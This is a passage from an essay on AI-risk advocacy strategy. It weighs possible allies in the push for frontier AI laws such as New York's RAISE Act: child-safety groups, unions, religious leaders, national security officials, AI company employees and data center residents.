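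The RAISE Act also shows the limits of what a small movement can win. Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with weaker wording from SB 53, and legislators then negotiated a few stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). More allies might have helped, but the data center bill had more than 60 memos of support from outside groups, and Hochul still had not signed it six months after it passed.

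*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and one, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with a single Republican backer. Meanwhile, Congress has passed a law on who pays for data centers' power lines, a smaller demand that was easier to meet, as in the bargaining example.

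AI-risk advocates therefore need partners who have votes and are concerned about AI itself, as child-safety groups are. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had campaigned for children's online safety, led the effort to remove it. The vote protected state laws on frontier models as well as those on chatbots.

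But AI companies can also make separate deals with child-safety groups by adding age checks and parental controls. New York passed its companion chatbot law separately from the RAISE Act, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. A parents' group that gets a good chatbot law has no more reason than a ratepayer who gets a good tariff to keep fighting for limits on frontier models.

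Unions are divided. Mark McManus, who leads a plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said New York's pause "kills good-paying union jobs". Unions whose members could lose their jobs to AI have a different interest, and they may be harder to satisfy with concessions than residents are. A company can build a sound wall without changing its product, but it can't easily promise that AI will replace nobody, because replacing labor is much of what customers pay for. Axios cites a Pew Research Center poll in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021. Among adults under 30, the main reason for concern was fear of losing jobs.

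A union might still settle for retraining or a say in how employers use AI, neither of which would reduce the risk of losing control of an advanced model. But a union that wanted AI to advance more slowly would have a lasting reason to support limits on it.

Religious leaders are also difficult to buy off, but for a different reason. Many object to machines taking over human judgment and are not asking for money. Pope Leo XIV has made AI one of the main themes of his papacy. Support from religious leaders can give a campaign moral authority across party lines, as the Baptists did in Yandle's story. It helps less in settling the details of a bill, because people who agree on human dignity may disagree about which models the government should test.

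National security officials share some of AI-risk advocates' concerns, including cyberattacks and AI that helps people build biological weapons. Many would support testing models and controlling exports of advanced chips. But they also want the United States to stay ahead of China, and the Pentagon has called xAI's Memphis data center critical to national security. AI-risk advocates who campaign against data centers may therefore lose these officials' support. Ending that campaign could make it easier for advocates to work with them, even though it would also end the alliance with climate and ratepayer groups.

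Some AI company employees also want stronger oversight. Brookings describes the Guardrails Alliance, a group that rank-and-file employees organized and that relies on small donations. It faces Leading the Future, an industry political committee that began with $140 million. The employees cannot match that money, but they know how companies train and test models, and making data centers quieter gives them no reason to stop seeking oversight.

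Residents can also keep helping after they settle. A group that has won a fair electricity rate can still sign a letter in favor of testing AI models, because signing would not put its settlement at risk. AI-risk advocates would be more likely to get that signature if they had supported the group at its hearings.
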